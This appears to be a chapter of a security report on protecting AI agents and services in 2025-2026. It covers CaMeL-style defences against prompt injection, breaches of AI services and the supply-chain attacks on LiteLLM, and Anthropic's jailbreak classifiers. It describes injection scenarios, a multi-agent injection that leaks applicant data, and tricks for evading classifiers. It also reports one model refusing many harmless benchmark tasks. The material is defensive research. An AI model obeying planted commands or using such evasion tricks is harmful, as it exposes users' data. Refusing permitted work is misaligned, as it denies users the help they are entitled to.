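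Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Following the explanation by Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, CaMeL would handle the manager's request like this:

1. The privileged model sees only her request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language: open the notes, find the address, fetch the contract, send it. It finishes the program before the software opens any document.
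2. When the program needs the address, the quarantined model reads the notes. It has to return something in the form of an email address, and it can't call a tool.
3. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, attaches labels to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. Whatever the program derives from that data inherits the labels, so the address carries the label of the notes.
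4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. One policy might let the assistant read mail freely but send it only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't on the trusted list, the interpreter asks the manager to approve it.

The interpreter and the policies are ordinary code, so an attacker can't override them with persuasive wording. Text in the notes can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

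The split could also help with privacy. The privileged model never receives the mail, so a company could rent a powerful model for planning and run a smaller one on its own machines for reading, without sending the contract's contents to the planning model's developer.

### How many tasks the protection costs

Researchers usually use AgentDojo to measure how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. The benchmark has 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with commands planted in the data that the agent reads. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

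Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a lead agent and ran the tasks with and without CaMeL on every agent. The task figures below come from runs without attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
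|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

The two strongest models lost far fewer tasks than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Fable 5's small loss is weak evidence. It refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its task figures in the table cover only the 45 tasks without refusals, so the gap is three tasks. Over all 97 tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 53.6%. In a separate industrial maintenance test, its success rate fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5 lost only about five points.

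Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL sets the plan before the agent reads any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that the job needs another step and take it, but an agent running CaMeL can take that step only if the plan already includes it. A better planner will anticipate more steps, but it still has to plan without access to the contents of unopened files.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on recipients or data, because any choice would have been arbitrary. The losses in the table therefore come from planning in advance. A company that also restricted where its data could go would lose more tasks or have to approve more actions.

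GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL, which prevented no attacks because none had succeeded without it. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested. A benchmark of fixed attacks can measure the drop in completed tasks much better than the protection CaMeL provides.

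Small models fare much worse with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on the original AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run cheaply. Successful attacks fell from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. Many of the models struggled to write a program that would run, and Granite-4.2-8B failed in 68% of attempts. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, partly because it repeatedly prompted the models to repair their programs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured nearly three times the tokens on a typical task with the larger GPT-4o.

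Their own system, CapLite, uses software instead of the model to set the rules. The software works out from the tool descriptions which actions change something, and fixes that list before the agent reads any outside data. CapLite then allows a listed action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or destination. No attack succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent, but it completed only 28.1% of tasks. Progent, a looser defence in which the model writes its own permissions, completed 43.8% but let 676 attacks through.

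### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL restricts only actions, so hidden text can still falsify a summary. If the manager asks for a reply to a customer, hidden text in the customer's email could change what the draft says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such a draft could carry confidential details in invisible characters. CaMeL can block the message only if those details are correctly labeled as off limits to the recipient.

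Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has enough trouble with such rules himself. *SPA* (2026) points out that rules written separately for each tool guarantee security only if they are correct and complete. For example, if Larkfield trusted every address at one of its suppliers, anyone who broke into an account there could receive Larkfield's contracts.

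CaMeL assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It therefore doesn't address jailbreaks or commands hidden in a tool's description. It also doesn't correct overly broad file permissions, such as those on Larkfield's payroll folder.

The interpreter has gaps too. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that it can miss indirect influence. When an untrusted value determines whether the program changes another value, the second value may keep its trusted label.

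The researchers themselves discovered a weakness in systems whose agents give each other work. They asked a lead agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted a command, and a third sent messages. All three ran CaMeL. The command didn't affect the plans of the lead agent or the database agent, but the lead agent put the summary, including the command, into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated the instructions as its user's request and added to its plan an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

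The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, with the interpreter enforcing the separation. This stopped the few attacks that had still worked, but GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

### Simpler restrictions

Builders can apply the same principle without a custom interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe four simpler patterns besides the two-model split and CaMeL's approach.

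| Pattern | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can do only what the developers thought of |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Outside text can still change the details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified, and many jobs don't divide this way |
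| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | It deals with commands in the prompt, not those in retrieved documents |

The second pattern offers less protection than it may seem to. Suppose an assistant that tidies files commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Each command is harmless by itself, but hidden text could still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

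Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb based partly on Willison's three conditions for a leak. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that an attacker tricks into making a payment. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

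Meta suggests that an email assistant either read mail only from trusted senders or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Trusting senders is the weaker option, because a colleague at Larkfield could innocently forward the brochure. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false answers and is hard to apply to an agent working unsupervised in the background.

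Least privilege, the old principle of giving a program only the access it needs, limits the damage a deceived assistant can do, much as correct file permissions do for other programs. An assistant often needs less access than its user has. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For example, an assistant that summarises mail doesn't need permission to send any, even if its user has it.

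Blocking outward channels works only if the builder finds every channel through which data can leave, including web page requests, which were used in the Rovo and Grok leaks. CapLite therefore treats opening a web address as an outward action and refuses any address the user didn't give. Xu, Liu and Nakayama tested this on eight models by planting commands to open an attacker's address. The unprotected agents obeyed in 85 of 168 attempts, and those using CapLite or CaMeL never did.

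### Asking people less often

Most of these designs ask a person to approve an action when the software can't decide. An attentive person would notice many attacks, such as an email that sends a contract to a stranger, but people who see the same question dozens of times a day start to approve by habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. They also advise against exempting messages to coworkers from approval, since an attacker could use one to ask a coworker to ignore a security alert.

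Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that researchers have judged designs like CaMeL unfairly. Published comparisons require the protected agent to finish without help but place no limits on the unprotected agent, even though in practice companies require people to approve its important actions. The team therefore counted how many approvals each kind of agent would need on AgentDojo.

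With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data much as CaMeL does, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. When nobody was available to approve actions, the first agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%.

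Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action. If a trusted customer emails a list of ten jobs, the manager can approve the email once, and the agent does all ten without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, but a careless approval can do far more harm. If the email contains hidden text, her approval makes that text trusted too.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the actions that would need approval and assumed that users would approve harmless ones and stop attacks. The results are good evidence that labels reduce the number of approval requests. People might plausibly answer the remaining requests more carefully, but this is untested.

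The same study found little conflict between usefulness and containment when a task doesn't depend on what the agent reads. On simulated copies of Reddit and the programming site GitLab, agents had to post a comment or vote for a post despite text planted on the page to divert them. The planted text diverted unprotected agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia prevented every diversion without needing any approvals, and it completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agents. Its planner never saw the planted text, so the text couldn't confuse it.

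### Larkfield's assistant under the new rules

Suppose Larkfield's vendor rebuilds the assistant to follow CaMeL's design, and the stranger's brochure arrives again. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the new messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. The brochure still contains the instruction to find the harbour contract and email it. But the program doesn't search the shared drive or send anything, and the quarantined model has no tools, so the attack fails before the assistant opens the contract.

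If one quarantined model reads all the messages together, the brochure could make it leak another customer's email through an image's web address, as in EchoLeak. The vendor should therefore have the quarantined model summarise each message separately, as in the map-reduce pattern, and stop the chat window from loading outside images, so that the brochure could distort only its own summary.

Other requests would become slower, or impossible:

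| The manager's request | What the rebuilt assistant does |
|---|---|
| Send the harbour contract to an address she types | Sends it, if the policy allows that recipient to read it |
| Send it to the address given in a customer's email | Asks her to approve the address first |
| Tell all regular customers about a price change | Works out the list from her mailbox, then asks her to check it |
| Do whatever the harbour authority asks for in its latest email | Shows her the email, so that she can decide what to do and give the instructions herself |

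Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected an email assistant to lose little usefulness if its plans were flexible enough, because the order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. The benchmark results suggest that this was optimistic for most models. Still, Larkfield should be willing to give up the request in the last row. That request requires the assistant to obey an email from outside the company, and a genuine request from the harbour authority may look just like an attacker's.

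### Adoption by late 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft brought this approach into a released product by adding FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The design comes from an earlier Microsoft paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software labels all content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner can read untrusted text. After it does, the software treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted too and requires approval for any consequential action.

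Microsoft has also built prototypes around GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, a programming agent. In one scenario it considers, a stranger's request on a public software project makes the agent reveal material from a private one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes all the steps and branches in advance, and a quarantined model examines the screenshots.

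When it released FIDES, Microsoft wrote that most agents in use still relied on a defensive system prompt or a homemade list of permitted actions. Human approval is also common. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot's chat tool for programmers reads files on its own but asks before doing anything else. Larkfield can't add FIDES to an assistant it bought as a finished product. The vendor would have to build in the labels and write a policy for every tool, and Larkfield would still have to decide which recipients to trust.

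## 2025 to 2026: AI services installed without ordinary security

Designs such as CaMeL limit what a manipulated model can do, but they depend on the software around the model being secure, and often it isn't. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders got into AI services without manipulating a model. They used stolen keys, a guessable password and databases that had no access controls.

### Two databases open to anyone

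In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked how well DeepSeek protected its systems. They found about 30 public DeepSeek sites and, within minutes, a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. A visitor had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have copied files from the server.

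DeepSeek closed the database promptly once Wiz reported it. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else had found it first.

A year later Wiz found a similar problem at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said an AI tool had written all of its code. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site stored its data with Supabase, a database service popular with people who build software with AI. Supabase gives each site a key that any visitor's browser can read. This is safe only if the developer also sets rules for which records a visitor may see or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could read and change everything in the database.

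Moltbook's exposed database contained access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, and anyone who copied a token could post as that agent. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations included keys to OpenAI accounts belonging to the agents' owners, so those accounts were exposed too.

Visitors could also change the data. Wiz's researchers showed this by editing a live post, even after Moltbook's first repair had stopped them from reading the most sensitive tables. Because agents read the posts on Moltbook, an attacker could have used this ordinary database mistake to put a prompt injection in front of thousands of them.

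Wiz argued that AI programming tools did not yet handle access controls for developers. Moltbook is a good example, but people forget these settings too, and Wiz has no evidence that AI wrote DeepSeek's settings. AI's clearer effect here was to let someone with no security experience put a service online and attract many users within days. Wiz suggested that AI tools could switch on the missing rules by default, which seems better than expecting every such founder to know about them.

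### The hiring chatbot's test account

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees used McHire, a recruitment site built by Paradox.ai where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours looking for flaws in the site, as they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh. They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could only choose from prepared replies. They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai staff and logged in with "123456" as both the username and the password.

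The login made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants, so they needed a second flaw to reach real ones. McHire numbered its applicants' chats, and when an account requested a chat by number, the software didn't check whether that account was allowed to see it. Programmers knew about this kind of flaw long before chatbots. Carroll and Curry's own test application had a number slightly above 64 million. When they tried lower numbers, they received other applicants' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with tokens for logging in as those people.

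Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Their figure matches the number on their test application, so it may count chats rather than people, with repeat applicants counted more than once. According to Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, Paradox.ai told customers that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing candidates' information and that its records showed no other outsider using the account. The company also said that nobody else had logged in to the account since 2019 and that the account should have been closed.

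Paradox.ai called the lapse isolated, but Krebs found others. In June 2025, malware on the personal device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam stole hundreds of passwords, many of them weak variations on one another. At one point the developer used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked. It also said it had required a login system with multi-factor authentication since 2020, but the stolen data included the developer's credentials for that system and a login cookie set to expire in December.

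### Tokens that opened other companies' systems

DeepSeek, Moltbook and McHire exposed data they held themselves. The attack on Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, spread to its customers' other systems.

Companies that put Drift on their websites usually connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Salesforce then issues Drift an OAuth token, a string of characters that gives Drift access without anyone entering a password. Whoever holds the token has the same access. Drift stored these tokens for all its customers.

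From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, according to The Record. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user, and later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder had entered the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how the thieves then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. The thieves deleted their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs still recorded what they had done. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, though that figure doesn't measure how much each one lost.

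In its first public notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google explained the theft six days later. On 28 August, Google widened its warning to every token stored in Drift, because the thieves had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Drift could connect to hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. A customer who had reconnected only Salesforce would have left its other Drift connections exposed for another week.

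The attack did not depend on Drift's use of AI or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. But a chatbot is much more useful when it can look up and record information, so customers have a reason to connect it to their other systems, and each connection adds another token that the vendor must keep safe.

### A package poisoned twice

LiteLLM is a free program that lets a company send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through a single gateway, so the gateway often holds the company's keys for all of these providers. Programmers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public library of Python software.

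In March 2026 attackers got their own code into LiteLLM by first tampering with Trivy, a tool that programmers use to scan software for security flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Based on that account and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attack went as follows:

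1. On 19 March the attackers made Trivy's published links point to a malicious release that stole credentials.
2. On 24 March LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy. It had no instruction to use a particular version, so it fetched the malicious one, which stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.
3. The attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.
4. Machines that installed either version sent the attackers whatever cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets the malware could find.

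The attackers could use those secrets to poison other packages. Three days later they poisoned Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Datadog and Snyk, which sell security products, trace the attack to Trivy, and so do the administrators of PyPI and LiteLLM.

Sources differ widely on how long the two versions were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, using PyPI's download logs, puts it at 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI removed the packages itself, which favours its figure, but FutureSearch gives exact clock times that fit LiteLLM's account. Neither download count shows how many companies lost secrets, since automated systems often install the same package many times a day.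 Using the longer period is safer for a company checking its own records.

Many of the affected companies had probably never chosen LiteLLM. A programmer who installed another AI tool that morning could have received LiteLLM with it. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was not affected because it specified exact versions of its components.

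In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's makers listed a shared build environment among the contributing causes. They rebuilt their release system with separate environments, hired outside auditors, began paying for reports of flaws, and started signing their server images so users could verify the images' origin. They also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones.

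On 21 October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and this time its new release system built, signed and published the malware, as LiteLLM acknowledged. The attack began with a master key that someone had put in a public code repository in May, according to Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that nobody had revoked the key. The attackers used it to steal three GitHub tokens, which they then used to submit and approve the malicious release, according to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

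The October malware stole more than the March version. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools, and the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. The malware also reached the server images, which had been safe in March. LiteLLM has not attributed the October attack to TeamPCP or anyone else.

The October attack exposed a limit of the advice LiteLLM had followed. PyPI had recommended Trusted Publishers partly because they let users notice a release that did not come through a project's usual process. That would have helped in March, when the attackers bypassed the process, but in October they published through it, so the signature was genuine. PyPI had also recommended that a person approve each release, but an attacker with the right stolen tokens can approve it too.

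PyPI also suggested that programmers set their tools to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, which would have worked both times. Anyone who waited that long would never have received the malicious LiteLLM versions, because others discovered them within hours. Urgent security fixes would also arrive late, unless the programmer made an exception for them. The delay only helps if somebody finds the malware during those three days. PyPI had 13 reports from users in March, and if everyone waited, it would depend more on researchers who scan new packages.

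Attackers have also used other parts of the AI supply chain. In May 2026 a separate campaign poisoned more than 170 packages, including one from the French AI company Mistral. Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) also describes malicious "skills" in agent marketplaces. Skills are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. They can contain both code and instructions, so users who install one are trusting code and instructions written by a stranger.

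### Fast repairs, slow discovery

| Case | How long the weakness or intrusion lasted | Time taken to close it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start unknown; the logs went back to 6 January 2025 | "Promptly" after the report, according to Wiz |
| McHire | The test account dated from 2019 | Login closed in under two hours, everything repaired in about 29 hours |
| Drift | Intruder in Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025; data theft from 8 August to at least 18 August | Tokens for Salesforce cancelled on 20 August |
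| Moltbook | Start unknown | Just under three hours from the first detailed report to the last repair |
| LiteLLM, March | 46 minutes or 2 hours 32 minutes on PyPI | 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report, according to PyPI |
| LiteLLM, October | Key public since May; malware on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes | Server images replaced about an hour after the PyPI version |

Most of these companies acted quickly once they were told about the flaws, but nobody had looked for them earlier. According to Communications of the ACM, Paradox.ai set up the McHire test account in 2019, so an attacker could have guessed its password at any time in the about six years before Carroll and Curry did. It is less clear how long the check on chat numbers had been missing, and therefore how long real applicants were at risk.

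Repair times also measure only the vendor's work. Salesloft could cancel Drift's tokens, but its customers then had to search their Salesforce data for passwords that employees had typed into support tickets, and change them. LiteLLM's users had to replace every secret on any machine that had run the malware.

### Why the protections were missing

Wiz blames the rapid adoption of AI. Wiz has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, but the explanation clearly fits Moltbook, and it may fit DeepSeek, whose user numbers were growing quickly. It fits McHire less well, because Paradox.ai created the test account three years before ChatGPT came out.

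A more general cause is that the companies had lost track of their accounts and keys. Paradox.ai forgot an account, and LiteLLM's makers overlooked a key. Neither is hard to remove once somebody knows it exists, so security teams keep an inventory of accounts, keys and connected services. AI tools make that inventory harder to maintain because a single assistant may need keys for the model, the database, the mail system and a dozen other tools.

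Outside audits can miss security gaps. Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against two widely used security standards. It also ran penetration tests every year, but they missed the account. The company told Krebs that, at the time of the 2019 audit, it did not hold its contractors to the standards it followed internally. A customer such as Larkfield would have seen two certificates and had no practical way to discover the problem.

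The stolen keys were valuable because they gave broad access for a long time. Joshua Wright, a security trainer and consultant, uses the term "authorization sprawl" for attackers moving between systems with access that someone has already granted. Security software may not detect them because each login is valid. PyPI has a similar problem with its older publishing tokens, which a thief can use months after stealing them. Tokens that expire within minutes would have hampered the March attack on LiteLLM. Drift is harder to secure because it had to reach customers' records at any hour without a person present, but customers could still have limited which records it could read.

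Companies and users also leave secrets where intruders know to look. Programs commonly read their keys from configuration files or from settings passed by the operating system, and the LiteLLM malware collected both. The thieves who robbed Drift's customers searched support tickets for secrets, and Moltbook's users put keys in private messages. In March 2026, a few days before the first attack, LiteLLM's makers reported a bug in which some custom guardrails, the components that check requests for harmful content, could expose users' keys in plain text in the logs.

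Many vendors make it hard to report a problem. Carroll and Curry found no contact address at Paradox.ai, so they emailed random people there. By their account, the company's security page just told visitors not to worry about security. Piao and colleagues had found that many other AI vendors also lacked a contact address.

Customers may not hear about a problem even after the vendor has fixed it. Flaws in software that customers install usually receive a CVE number, a public identifier that security teams use to track what they must repair. LiteLLM published one in 2026 for an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys. But the researchers' reports on DeepSeek, McHire and Moltbook give no CVE number. The vendors repaired those services on their own servers, so a company that tracks risks by CVE number would never have learned that its job applicants' chats had been open to strangers.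 Vendors can assign numbers to flaws they repair on their own servers, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak.

LiteLLM now gives fixes for its most severe flaws to users of a private registry before publishing them, because AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into a working attack. This protects registry users, but other users wait longer for the fixes and don't know in the meantime that they need them.

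### What the surveys count

Few companies know which AI tools their staff use. Samsung had this problem with ChatGPT in 2023, and it hasn't gone away. Akamai, which sells security and network services, reports that 47% of AI conversations at companies take place through personal accounts. Another 14% use a work email address with a personal licence, so the employer doesn't control those either. The differences between products are large:

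| Product | How staff mostly reach it |
|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise | Company-managed accounts, 98% of conversations |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Company-managed accounts, 91% |
| ChatGPT, Claude, the separate Copilot chatbot, DeepSeek | Personal accounts, more than 60% |

These figures count conversations, not people. Akamai says the heaviest 5% of users create a disproportionate share of the risk, so a few heavy users with personal accounts could have produced much of the 47%. Some employers allow personal accounts, so using one isn't always shadow AI. Akamai's summary does not give the number of companies or conversations behind the percentages, which makes them hard to apply elsewhere. The contrast between products is more informative, because it suggests that staff use a company account when the company provides one for the product they want.

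Akamai also says that staff move most of this data by copying and pasting, which older leak-prevention tools may miss because they monitor files leaving the company. Browser extensions are another weak point. Nearly 75% of AI extensions request permissions that Akamai considers high or critical, and 16% have a publicly known flaw, compared with 11% of extensions in general. An employee can install one in seconds, and it may then be able to read every page they open, including pages on the company's own systems.

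IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of that group lacked proper AI access controls. The 97% therefore describes about 76 of roughly 78 organisations, though people often repeat it as a share of all companies.

The figure also lacks a comparison group. If nearly all the other organisations in the study lacked such controls too, the 97% would not show whether the controls prevent incidents. IBM sells AI and security services, so it has reasons to publicise the number. The individual cases are better evidence because each shows which missing control let the intruder in.

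### What standards and law require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The profile adapts the institute's general security framework, which many companies already use, to AI systems and to attacks that use AI. It is voluntary.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell software with secure default settings, repair flaws throughout a stated support period, and provide a contact address for reporting them. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. These rules address several of the failures above. However, the Act covers products and mostly excludes services that run entirely on the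 vendor's servers. A website chatbot like Olivia might therefore escape rules that would apply to a program Larkfield installs on its own computers.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering such a service, since it treats software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Vendors of high-risk systems must make them resistant to attack, and organisations that deploy them must monitor them and keep logs. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Separate duties to secure the most capable general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

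Even without either act, a company is responsible for personal data in Europe because the General Data Protection Regulation has required appropriate security since 2018, whether or not a product contains AI. If Larkfield recruited staff in the EU through a chatbot and its vendor exposed the applicants' chats, the vendor would have to tell Larkfield without undue delay. Larkfield would then normally have 72 hours to notify the regulator, even though the database and password belonged to someone else.

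## 2025 to 2026: Classifiers that screen requests, and the cost of false alarms

Better passwords and designs like CaMeL protect a company from outsiders, but they do not prevent a model developer's own customers from getting the model's help with crimes. Safety training alone had proved too weak to prevent this, so developers added classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much classifiers reduce harmful answers. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used a sample of prompts that people had written to get past an early version of the company's classifiers. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The figure was probably this low because the attackers had often softened their questions. Safety training reduced it only to 14%. A classifier on the input reduced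 it to 2%, and a second one on the output reduced it to 0.5%.

### Written rules and invented examples

Anthropic's method starts from a list of rules in plain English, which the company calls a constitution. The rules describe kinds of content to block and similar kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, they block advice on purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. The rules on what to allow matter as much as the rules on what to block, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to block chemistry in general.

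A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and train a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

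The input classifier reads a request before the model answers. The output classifier scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. The input classifier also checks for attempts to agree on a code with the model, since an output classifier that doesn't receive the request can't interpret a coded answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for paying customers to accept.

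The researchers then built a usable version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But people had spent their thousands of hours of attacks on the earlier system and had not tried to break this one, so the small rise in refusals does not apply to the system they tested. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

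The contest also exposed an ordinary software bug. For a time, the system sent attackers up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

### A cheaper design that reads the whole exchange

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around the first design. Attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a harmless-looking document, so the request never reached the input classifier in one piece. They also got the model to answer in innocent substitute words, which an output classifier couldn't interpret without the request. Such tricks make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack, but only to 49% under another, so a better trick might preserve more of the model's ability.

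The Anthropic team's remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run, and the team offset the increase by screening in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model already computes this activity, so the probe adds very little computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system blocks an exchange only if their combined score is high enough. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

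| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

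A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In 1,736 hours of attempts, only one such jailbreak beat the final version.

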